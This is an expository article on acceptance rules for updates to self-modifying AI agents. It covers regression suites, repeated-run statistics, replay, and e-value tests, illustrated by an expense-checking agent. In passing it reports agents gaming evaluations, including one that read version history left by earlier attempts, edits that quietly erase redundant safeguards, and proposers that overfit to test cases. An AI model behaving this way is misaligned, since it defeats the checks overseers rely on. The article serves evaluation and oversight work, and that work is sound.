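# Acceptance criteria for updates to self-modifying AI systems

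## What a self-modifying system changes and what an acceptance rule decides

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code or trained parameters, usually after it fails at a task. Most such systems today are agents, which combine a large language model with software that lets it read files, call other programs and work through a task in many steps. Engineers call the prompts, memory, tools and code around the model its harness, or sometimes scaffold. A lasting change affects every later task, for better or worse, so each system needs a way to decide which changes to keep. The conditions a change must meet to be kept are the system's acceptance criteria.

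The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's configuration at time *t* as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where θ is the language model's weights, the numbers set during training, and Σ is the harness. An update replaces $A_t$ with $A_{t+1}$, and the agent starts its next task with the new configuration.

### One cycle in an office

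Suppose a company runs an agent that checks staff expense claims. The version in use is the incumbent. Over one week it gets several foreign claims wrong because it converts them at today's exchange rate instead of the rate on the date of the receipt. The proposer is the part of the system that generates changes, and is often the same language model under a different prompt. It reads the log of failures and writes a new standing rule that the agent must look up the exchange rate for the date of the receipt before approving any claim. The agent with that rule added is the candidate.

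A procedure called the gate then tests the candidate and accepts or rejects it. The gate runs the candidate on the suite, a fixed collection of past claims with known correct outcomes, and compares the results with the incumbent's. The candidate handles the foreign claims correctly, but the lookup returns an error for claims in the home currency, so the agent stops and leaves them unpaid. The gate rejects the candidate, and the proposer tries again with a rule that covers only foreign receipts. This candidate passes and becomes the new incumbent. The following week's failures come from the changed agent, and the next candidate has to beat that agent rather than the original.

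The first rule did repair the failure that prompted it, but that isn't enough to justify accepting an update, because the update may break more tasks than it fixes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the change in an agent's expected score into a part from tasks it used to fail and a part from tasks it used to get right. Suppose the incumbent fails 20 claims in 100, and a candidate repairs 6 of those 20 but breaks 8 of the other 80. The total change is 0.20 × 0.30 − 0.80 × 0.10 = −0.02, so the company ends up with 78 correct claims where it had 80. A test on only the 20 failed claims would show a 30% repair rate and miss the 8 new errors.

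Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a working version of this cycle and ran it on app-based digital work, command-line tasks and tool-using dialogue. Software outside the agent scores each turn and notifies the agent when the score stalls or drops well below its earlier peak. The agent then writes a candidate rule. With the rule in force, the gate replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected cases, which are past sessions stored with the measures on which they did well. It accepts the rule if the target measure rises by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in at least one failed session, and no measure in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more. The agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or the stored cases. Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244.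 Replay was not always possible, so the system accepted some of these after a weaker test without protected cases.

*Veritas* (2026), a project on generating automatic checkers for agent tasks, accepted far fewer changes, with only 4 of 32 rounds producing an accepted edit. A model proposed the edit in 12 of the 32 rounds, and the researchers designed it in the other 20. An acceptance rate is hard to interpret on its own because a lax acceptance rule and a good proposer both raise it.

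### What can change, and how easily people can check and undo it

| Part | Example in the expense agent | Inspecting it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions that open every task | Read the text | Restore the old text |
| Behavioural rules | "For foreign receipts, use the rate on the receipt's date" | Read each rule; conflicts between rules are harder to spot | Delete the rule |
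| Memory | A note that one hotel chain sends its invoices late | Read the entries, of which there may be thousands | Delete the entry; later notes may rest on it |
| Tools | A currency-lookup function | Read and test its code | Remove it or restore the old version |
| Code | The routine that decides when to ask a manager | Compare versions line by line | Return to the earlier version |
| Weights | A model retrained on past claims | Test its behaviour; the numbers are not readable as rules | Reload the saved weights whole; a single lesson is hard to remove |

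Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower and costlier, with stable effects across all of the agent's behaviour. In *SAGE*, a study of acceptance rules for agents that edit their own written skill documents, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) object that storing knowledge in weights prevents people from supervising the improvement process. Code falls somewhere between written documents and weights in how easily people can supervise it. A reviewer can read one edit, but dozens of accumulated edits may produce logic that nobody follows any more.

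An update that is easy to undo may still have lasting effects. The skill document in SAGE is plain text, so anyone could restore last week's copy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat an accepted edit as irreversible, which seems fair for the loop they study, since later edits build on it and a damaging change stays in the document. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that a saved version of a trained model can often be restored, but not the computing time spent on the wrong path or the opportunities missed by not taking another. Similarly, restoring the expense agent's old rules does not recover money it has already paid out.

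### Lasting updates and passing ones

An agent that gets a claim wrong, rereads the receipt and tries again has not updated itself if nothing from the second attempt lasts beyond the task. Ren and colleagues distinguish the configuration from the execution state, the plans and working notes that an agent normally discards when a task ends. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also requires, in its definition, that the change have a persistent effect on how the agent acts.

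In Self-Refine (2023), a model criticises and rewrites its own answer within a single episode, and the benefit clearly ends there. Reflexion (2023), in which the agent writes itself a lesson after a failure, is a borderline case. Wang and colleagues class these lessons as a short-term buffer whose benefit fades, while *EvoTest* (2025) describes the agent adding them to its prompt for later episodes. Both descriptions fit, because a lesson survives the attempt and lasts as long as the buffer does. As a practical test, a change needs an acceptance rule if it would make a later, fresh session on an unrelated claim run differently.

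A change can also take effect before it is accepted. In the system of Tayebati and colleagues, a candidate rule has to be in force during its trial so that its effects can be measured. The gate controls whether the rule persists across sessions, so an unproven rule may influence some work before it is accepted or rejected.

### Accepting a trained version and accepting a way of training

When a system updates its weights, "accept the update" can mean two different decisions, which Wu and colleagues separate. They measure a system's worth by its expected score, $U(s) = \mathbb{E}[r(s, Z)]$, where *s* is the system, *r* is its score and *Z* is whatever varies at random from one observation to the next. A candidate is an improvement if its *U* exceeds the incumbent's. The meaning of *Z* depends on what the system is about to adopt.

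Suppose the company retrains its model with a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training), and the result handles 1,000 fresh claims better than the incumbent. Here *Z* is a claim, and the 1,000 paired observations are evidence about this one trained model. The company may have good grounds to install the model, but it has much weaker grounds to adopt the lower learning rate for all future training, because this run may have been lucky. For that decision, *Z* is a whole training run with fresh randomness, and one observation is the difference between a run of the new procedure and a run of the old one. Ten pairs of runs give ten observations, no matter how many claims each model processes.

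The inference also fails in the other direction, because a procedure that is better on average will still sometimes produce a bad model. Each model therefore needs its own test. Wu and colleagues demonstrate only the first kind of acceptance on a trained network. In a short run on ImageNet-100, an image-recognition dataset, their gate accepted one trained version and then rejected a candidate trained from it. Their older comparisons across many training runs were inconclusive.

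Harnesses raise the same issue. Ren and colleagues describe "meta-level" skills, which are stored routines that an agent uses to edit itself. If one edit made by such a routine gets a good result, that is evidence about the edit but only weak evidence about the routine.

### From proof to measurement

For a long time the acceptance step was a person. Ren and colleagues recount the case of EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving heuristics. Its success depended heavily on its user, who read the output and pruned the unproductive changes by hand. (Jürgen Schmidhuber, who made this criticism in 1987, is a co-author of the survey.)

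Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed to replace the person with a proof. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the initial code, the costs and rewards of actions, and a utility function, which assigns a value to the machine's expected future. It looks for a pair: a program that would rewrite the machine, and a proof that running it is worthwhile. The rewrite goes ahead only if the proof establishes

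$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching}).$$

The right-hand side covers continuing to search, which includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof of the inequality shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states this, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine may rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine accepts any rewrite that is provably at least as good as continuing to search.

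However, a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Wu and colleagues point out that the axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone is not an obstacle. But the model and the proof are hard to obtain for a complicated learning system. For the expense agent, somebody would have to write axioms about how employees fill in forms.

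In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark results. Their system is a coding agent that edits its own code while the language model stays frozen. It keeps an archive of versions, which starts with one member. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and the parent studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and builds it into a copy of itself. The system tests the new version on 10 coding tasks and, if that version can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, if a version solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two, the system extends its test to 200 tasks in total.

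The archive keeps any version that compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores below its parent. The scores are used afterwards to choose the next parent. A version's chance of selection rises with its score, falls with the number of working offspring it already has, and never reaches zero. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, and the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Performance dipped twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, so a rule that required a gain at every step would have ended that lineage before it produced the agent.

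For a search in a sandbox, that is a decent argument against strict gates. Zhang and colleagues also ran a variant that always built on its latest working version, and it did worse. But an archive can hold weak versions without harming anyone, whereas the expense agent has only one version in service, and it handles real claims. A system can use a loose rule for what a search may build on and a strict one for what goes into service.

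Several works of 2026 take up the strict rule. Wang and colleagues complain that almost all research has gone into proposing better edits, while the usual acceptance rule keeps any edit that raises the average score. *Self-Harness* (2026) lets a model propose limited edits to its own harness. According to Cai and colleagues, it accepts an edit only if the total score rises on the development tasks or on a held-out set and falls on neither. Wu and colleagues keep the structure of Schmidhuber's scheme but replace the proof with a statistical certificate.

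### Four criteria

An acceptance rule can apply four criteria to a candidate. Validation gain is whether the candidate scores higher than the incumbent on cases not used to design the update. Regressions are any results worse than the incumbent's by more than a stated margin. Safety constraints are limits on behaviour and permissions that the candidate must respect, however large its gains. The fourth criterion is the resources needed to run and test the candidate.

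A higher average score is not enough to justify accepting an update, because the average can rise while the agent starts failing cases it used to solve. Wang and colleagues found that edits accepted under the usual acceptance rule broke up to 42.8% of the items the agent already solved. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a learner that keeps enlarging the range of models it can reach may lose the ability to learn from limited data, even though each step looked like an improvement. To prevent this, they require a validation gain and cap that range.

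A ban on regressions is not enough because an update that changes nothing passes it, and so does a gate that rejects every proposal.

An acceptance rule cannot rely on safety constraints alone, because an agent that refuses every expense claim violates none of them but does no work. The constraints still need their own test, since task scores can miss the loss of one. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines how gates let redundant safeguards disappear. Tests cannot detect the deletion of one safeguard while a second still covers for it. If the expense agent checks twice that a manager has approved large claims, an edit that removes one check will score as well as before, and a later edit may remove the other. *Self-Harness* acknowledges that higher-stakes changes would need stronger gates than the requirement that the pass rate not fall.

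Low cost is not enough to justify accepting an update, because an agent that does nothing costs the least, but a gate that ignores cost can accept wasteful updates. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that unconstrained editing of a whole harness easily leads to memorising the development tasks and using more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. Careful gating also costs money. The system of Tayebati and colleagues, with its repairs included, cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent.

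## The fixed suite of past cases

Whether the expense agent passes the gate depends on which claims the company stored and how the gate runs them. The agent changes files and databases as it works and rarely takes exactly the same steps twice, so a list of questions with right answers would not be enough to test it.

### What one case contains

Suppose an employee stayed in Prague and claimed 4,200 Czech crowns. The company owes €168 at the rate on the date of the receipt, which was 25 crowns to the euro. It would pay €175 at today's rate of 24. A stored case built from this claim has six parts.

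| Part | In the Prague case |
|---|---|
| Input | The receipt and the claim form |
| Starting state | A copy of the claims database and the exchange-rate table from the day the claim arrived |
| Permitted tools | Receipt reader, rate lookup and approval function, with no access to real payments |
| Grader | A script that reads the claims database after the run |
| Expected outcome | One approved claim for €168.00 |
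| Tolerance | Five cents either way |

The grader reads the database because an agent's final message is poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists. The guide also advises grading what the agent produced rather than the order of its steps, since agents often find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. Safety cases need an exception because a step itself may be forbidden, such as approving a large claim before the manager has seen it.

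If the Prague case had a tolerance of €10, it would pass the error it is meant to catch. A tolerance can also be too tight. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research results, the expected answer to one question was 96.124991… and the grader marked 96.12 wrong. An Anthropic researcher found this and several other faults. After these were fixed, and with a less restrictive harness, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

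Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a course page on running such suites automatically, works through a case for a coding agent. The task is to add debug logging to an insurer's claim-status service. The case file lists the completed work it came from, the version of the code saved just before that work, the prompt, the two folders the agent may change, and five checks. One check looks for logged fields that carry a personal-data tag, and another looks for whole responses in the log. In the example, someone shortens the agent's standing instructions and removes a line that forbids logging responses. The agent then logs a free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. The check for tagged fields passes because that field has no tag, but the check for whole responses fails and blocks the shorter instructions.

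### Where cases come from

Past failures are the easiest source of cases. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. A suite this small is useful early on because early changes tend to have large effects, but a mature agent needs more and harder cases. The course page also requires the team responsible to write a case after every incident in live use and keep that case in the suite.

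A suite built only from failures leaves out most of what the agent does well. In the system of Tayebati and colleagues, a session enters the collection only after some measure has failed, so a session that went smoothly never becomes a case, not even a protected one. The expense company would do better to also store a random sample of ordinary successful claims, because nobody knows which of them the next update will break. Anthropic describes another way to add past successes, where tasks that were once hard for the agent "graduate" into the regression suite when it passes them reliably.

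People have to write most edge cases themselves, since few turn up in a week of normal work. For the expense agent, these might include a receipt in yen, which has no smaller unit, or a hotel bill in two currencies. Safety-boundary cases should fall on both sides of the boundary. If claims above €500 need a manager's approval, the suite needs one claim at €499, another at €501, and perhaps a third in which the employee writes that the manager has already agreed by phone. If the suite included only claims the agent must not approve, an agent that sent every claim to a manager would do well. Anthropic had this problem with web search, and its team had to test both questions that call for a search and questions the model should answer from what it knows.

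Before a case enters the suite, someone should check that it is fair. Anthropic's standard is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. A reference solution that passes every grader shows that the task is solvable. According to Anthropic's guide, if a strong model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken.

### Repair, protection and general gain

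A gate needs evidence that the update fixes the failure that prompted it, that the agent still succeeds on the cases it handled before, and that the agent is better overall, but no single set of cases can provide all three kinds of evidence.

To test the repair, the gate runs the failed cases and some close variants, such as hotel bills from other countries. A single pass on such a case is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the incumbent gets the Prague claim wrong in six attempts out of ten. An update that does nothing will still get it right in the other four. If the gate tries three such claims and requires success on only one, the useless update passes with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. The gate of Tayebati and colleagues can make this error because it compares each new run with the recorded one and requires an improvement in only one failed session. They acknowledge that they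 have not measured how often a second replay would give the same verdict. Running the incumbent several times on the same cases would expose the useless update.

An estimate of overall gain needs a sample of work chosen without looking at how either version performed. The failed cases and the protected cases can't provide this estimate. A candidate can't do worse than the incumbent on the failed cases, because the incumbent failed them all, and it can't do better on the protected cases, because the incumbent passed them all.

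The proposer may see only the repair cases. If it saw the general sample, it could write a rule that pays €168 for hotel bills from Prague, and the score would rise even though the agent had learned nothing about exchange rates. If it saw the protected cases, it could add an exception for each one and leave every similar claim broken. In *Self-Harness*, the proposer works from runs on one set of tasks, including examples of behaviour to preserve. A second set stays hidden from the proposer, and only the gate uses it. The split for SWE-bench Verified was 67 tasks to 33.

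For each of eight programming languages, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, used 20 tasks to develop the harness and kept 50 for a final measurement. Those 50 played no part in proposing or selecting edits. In *Self-Harness*, by contrast, the hidden tasks help decide every round, so the accepted edits can slowly adapt to them, as happens when any validation set is used repeatedly.

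A rejection can also leak information. In the expense example, the proposer narrowed its rule to foreign receipts after the home-currency claims had failed, so somebody must have disclosed those failures to it. Disclosing them was sensible, but those claims are now repair cases, and the protected set needs new home-currency claims to replace them.

Hiding the cases takes extra work when the agent can read files. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. The course page's procedure deletes the folder of cases from the agent's working copy and grades with a separate copy made before any run.

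### Replay, rerun and forward trial

Replaying a recording uses the least compute of any way to run a case. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision in a session. Full replay returns each recorded output in turn. It takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time, but the model and tools never run, so it tests only the code that connects them. In cut-point replay, a developer chooses some steps to run live with new code and takes the rest from the recording.

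The researchers tested both kinds of replay on six small incidents. In one, a trading agent misread a request for about $1,000 of shares as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Each incident had a repaired tool, and the researchers planted 192 small faults across these tools. Tests with cut-point replay flagged 51 of the faults, and tests that replayed everything flagged none. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 faults that cut-point replay missed, because the recorded input either never reached the faulty line or led to the same decision anyway. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore. None of the missed faults let the recorded unsafe action through. The models in this benchmark were simple stand-ins, so the experiment tests the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often replay would catch faults in a real agent.

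Replay works poorly for changes to prompts, rules or weights, since these alter what the model requests. The recording of the Prague claim contains the exchange rate on the day of the recording, but the candidate requests the rate on the receipt's date, which was not recorded. Chronicle matches recorded outputs to steps by name and order, so it would return the recorded rate, or stop with an error if the number of lookups had changed.

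A rerun restores the starting state and has the whole agent work through the case again. It can reveal changes in planning and tool choice as well as in the final result, so it is the natural main test for most updates. Its weak point is the rebuilt environment, where leftover files can make an agent look better than it is and a memory shortage can make several cases fail together. *Self-Harness* starts every task in a fresh environment. It also drops tasks that depend on unstable web pages or need images, which leaves 64 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The scores become steadier but no longer cover work that depends on the live web.

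Reruns can also stop too early. In Tayebati and colleagues' airline tests, the replay limit counted the agent's turns while the benchmark counted messages, so many replays ended before the agent reached the behaviour in question.

A forward trial runs the candidate on the tasks that come next and checks whether the old failure returns. It needs no rebuilt environment, and it can include kinds of work that nobody thought to store. But the later tasks differ from the earlier ones, there are no protected cases, and any mistakes affect real work. Tayebati and colleagues used forward trials on Terminal-Bench, where testing each rule by replay would have meant rebuilding the task environment. They watched three sessions and accepted a rule if the failure stopped or its rate fell by at least 0.05. When the system had no history of a failure, it counted the failure as having occurred in every earlier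 session. The gate then rejects a rule only if the failure returns in all three sessions. A failure that affects one session in ten would do so in only one trial in a thousand, even if the rule had no effect, so it is not surprising that the four Terminal-Bench runs rejected no rules.

### Passing once and passing every time

Software engineers have long called a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on identical code. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large projects to flakiness. The traditional response is to find the cause and remove it, but this is mostly impossible with agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) showed this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Across twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls how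 randomly a model chooses words), the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the same range and advises teams to measure the spread on their own tasks before calling a difference an improvement.

Repeated runs make it possible to ask two different questions about an agent. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

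$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. Seven successes in ten runs give a pass@3 of 0.99 and a pass^3 of 0.29. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance, the agent would have solved only about 0.5% of them five times running. The much higher figure means that it solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

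The relevant measure for the expense agent is pass^k, since each employee's claim gets one attempt. The pass@k measure suits tasks where someone checks several attempts and keeps the best.

A strict rule on protected cases can reject candidates that are no worse than the incumbent if the cases are noisy. Suppose the incumbent passes each of 40 protected cases 90% of the time, and the gate runs each case once and rejects the candidate after any failure. A candidate that behaves exactly like the incumbent will fail at least one case with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. At a pass rate of 99% per case, the probability is still about 33%. It makes sense to reserve the strict rule for cases that the incumbent passes every time in many runs, and to compare pass rates on the others.

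That comparison is expensive. Bhardwaj counts a regression when the pass rate falls by more than a set margin, and calls a test inconclusive when there are too few runs to tell. He estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing it, takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios that is 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000–75,000 for complex agents on leading models. That estimate looks low. A hundred runs are about right for detecting a fall from a known 90% to 80%, but if the incumbent's rate also has to be measured, the standard formula gives more than 200 runs of each version.

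Some tests don't require the tester to know the exact answer. Metamorphic testing, an older method that *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends as a foundation, checks whether the outputs of different runs are related as expected. For example, entering two receipts in the opposite order should leave the total unchanged. The paper also concludes that no comprehensive framework yet exists for managing randomness across an agent's prompts, models, tools and memory.

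Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single response matched the majority verdict of the 20 for 92.5% of the prompts, and using three responses raised agreement to 95%. The paper therefore recommends at least three samples per prompt. But the majority verdict is the wrong measure for a safety-boundary case, because it would count an agent as safe even if it revealed a colleague's bank details in 3 of 20 runs, a failure rate no company would accept.

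### When the grader is wrong

A grader's random errors hide part of a real difference. If it reverses 5% of its verdicts in each direction, a true gain of 4 points will show up on average as 3.6. Errors that depend on the update are more dangerous. While developing their system, Tayebati and colleagues found that the language models acting as judges were penalising the agent for harmless calls that read its own rule workspace. The judges blamed these calls in 14% of their sampled explanations and wrongly gave 31 scores of zero. New instructions cut the share to 0.17% and the wrong zeros to one, over 4,800 explanations. Scoring both versions with the same judge would not have removed the error, because only the version with the workspace makes those calls.

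Sometimes the case itself is wrong. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score while the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. In other cases, the correct outcome is unclear. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer. The airline might disagree, so the suite's owner has to decide whose view the expected outcome should reflect.

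Anthropic advises grading with code wherever possible and regularly comparing model judges with human experts. It also advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. People should read the records of failed runs, since they can't tell from the score alone whether the agent or the grader was at fault.

### How much a clean result shows

Suppose an update introduces a defect that makes the agent fail on 1% of claims. A suite of 100 randomly drawn cases has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 299 cases, a figure that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives. If the defect affects one claim in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 cases.

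The same calculation gives an upper bound after a clean result. If 300 independent cases produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that solves

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,$$

which is just under 1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Because −ln 0.05 is close to 3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* for any reasonably large number of cases *n*. Kaur traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

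The bound depends on the cases being independent, and 60 cases run five times each are not 300 independent cases. If the defect makes the agent fail every time on one kind of claim, the four extra runs of each case add nothing, and the upper bound is about 5%. For estimating an average score the repeats do help somewhat. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance of the average over *n* tasks with *T* runs each as

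$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term, so a fixed budget goes further on new cases than on repeats. The intraclass correlation is the between-task share of the total variance. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and tools, they measured values from 0.304 to 0.774. By their formula, 60 tasks run five times are then worth between 135 and 73 independent ones. (The paper also prints a simpler standard error that divides by *nT*, which is right only when the correlation is zero.)

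Published safety results can be misread in the same way. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, and an Anthropic figure counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times, so neither count can be treated as a number of independent trials.

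The bound also assumes that the cases are a random sample from real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often follow a different distribution, and a suite built from failures and incidents certainly does. The company can therefore apply 3/*n* only to its random sample of ordinary claims.

Hand-picked cases give no such bound, but they can be a far more efficient way to test for a suspected defect. In Kaur's example, an unsafe system fails a targeted test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time. Random prompts draw harm from the unsafe system 0.1% of the time and from the safe one 0.05% of the time. Passing the targeted test once is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts that produce no harm. The rates are illustrative, but they show why a suite should contain both a random sample and cases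 aimed at known dangers.

### Freezing the suite or refreshing it

A frozen suite lets the company compare this month's agent with last year's. Over time, though, employees start to submit different kinds of claims, and the agent begins to pass nearly every stored case. As Anthropic points out, a suite at 100% can still reveal regressions but can't show improvement. A refreshed suite stays closer to current work, but a change in the score may come from the new cases rather than from the agent.

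The usual compromise is to keep a permanent core of cases and rotate the rest. The core holds the incident cases, the safety-boundary cases and a set of old successes. The rest is a random sample of recent work, which the company replaces on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's course page describes a similar pattern, in which incident cases stay and new cases from monitoring replace those that every version now passes.

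For a single decision, the gate must run the incumbent and the candidate on the same cases with the same graders. The suite does not need to have stayed the same for years, but after every refresh the incumbent has to run on the new cases too. The core will still need an occasional correction. If the company raises its approval limit from €500 to €750, the correct outcome for the €501 claim changes, and the suite should keep the old version of the case with the date it stopped applying.

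## Validation gain: telling an improvement from noise

Suppose the gate runs both versions of the expense agent on 100 ordinary claims that the proposer has never seen. The incumbent gets 80 right and the candidate gets 82. Most self-modifying systems would keep the candidate, because they keep any change that raises the score. This rule makes no allowance for luck, which can easily produce a lead of 2 claims in 100. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls the rule greedy acceptance and proposes a statistical test to replace it.

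### Why a higher score is weak evidence

The two versions agree on most claims. Say that 5 claims come out right only with the candidate and 3 only with the incumbent, so that these 8 claims produce the whole difference. If the versions were equally good, each of the 8 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The candidate comes out ahead if it wins at least 5 of them, which has probability

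$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{56+28+8+1}{256}\approx 0.36.$$

The greedy rule would therefore accept a useless update more than a third of the time. A larger suite makes this slightly more likely because ties become rarer. If the versions differed on 80 claims, the probability would be about 46%. But a larger suite does prevent the rule from accepting seriously harmful updates, since a large loss rarely looks like a gain over many cases.

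Scores vary between identical runs, so two versions can differ on several cases even when the update has had no effect. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of a coding agent often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and they conclude that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. When the whole system was rerun on 624 patients without components that run after the ranking and cannot alter it, the share of patients with the right disease in first place still moved by 1 to 2.5 points.

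The problem gets worse when the gate picks the best of several candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this the winner's curse: the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 4 identical versions will score about 3 points above its true level on average, and the best of 16 about 5 points. *Parthenon Law* (2026), a legal agent that improves its own harness, shows how this can look like progress. It tested candidates on ten tasks, and their scores swung by several points from one step to the next, while the best accuracy so far rose from 45.3% to 55.8%. Some of that rise may be real, but the best score so far can't fall, and noise alone would make it rise.

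Noise is more likely to be mistaken for improvement when most proposals are poor. Hu and Tang let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. If a candidate is truly 3 points worse than the incumbent and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points, the greedy rule of accepting any higher score will still accept it 16% of the time. When it is accepted, its measured gain will average 1.6 points.

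One remedy is to require more than a higher score. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark of self-improving agents for scientific work, compares the greedy rule with a stricter guard. In one example, an update affects two test episodes, and noise alone makes each of them better 10% of the time and worse 10% of the time. A useless update then passes the greedy rule with probability 0.17 and the guard with probability 0.01, but the guard also cuts the chance of accepting a helpful update from 0.65 to 0.25. Any stricter rule involves this tradeoff, so it helps to get as much evidence as possible from each case.

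### Comparing the versions case by case

Some claims are harder than others. If the gate gave each version its own 100 claims, one version might simply get the easier set. The standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, far more than the 2-point lead. Running both versions on the same claims removes this source of error. Hu and Tang give the variance of the measured gain in such a paired comparison as

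$$\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of cases, *q* is the probability that exactly one version succeeds on a case, and Δ is the true difference in success rates. With *q* = 0.08 and Δ = 0.02, the standard error is about 2.8 points. Pairing has done as much as testing on nearly four times as many claims would have done.

Only cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which version is better. Statisticians call these cases discordant. Here, a discordant case is a win if the candidate gets it right and a loss if the incumbent does.

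### The PACE test

ZayxShawn's test keeps a running measure of evidence, known as an e-value. The evidence *E* starts at 1, and the gate goes through the cases in turn. It multiplies *E* by 1.5 after a win and by 0.5 after a loss, and leaves it alone otherwise. After *w* wins and *l* losses,

$$E = 1.5^{\,w}\times 0.5^{\,l}.$$

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as *E* reaches 20. If the cases run out first, it rejects.

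For the expense agent, 5 wins and 3 losses give 7.59 × 0.125 = 0.95. This is slightly less evidence than the gate started with, so the candidate with 82 correct claims fails. With 11 wins and 2 losses, the result would be 86.5 × 0.25 = 21.6, and the candidate would pass.

The multipliers correspond to a gambler who stakes half of his money on the candidate at each discordant case. Let *p* be the probability that such a case is a win. The average multiplier is

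$$1.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5+p,$$

which is at most 1 whenever the candidate is no better than the incumbent, because *p* is then at most one half. On average, a useless candidate's evidence does not grow.

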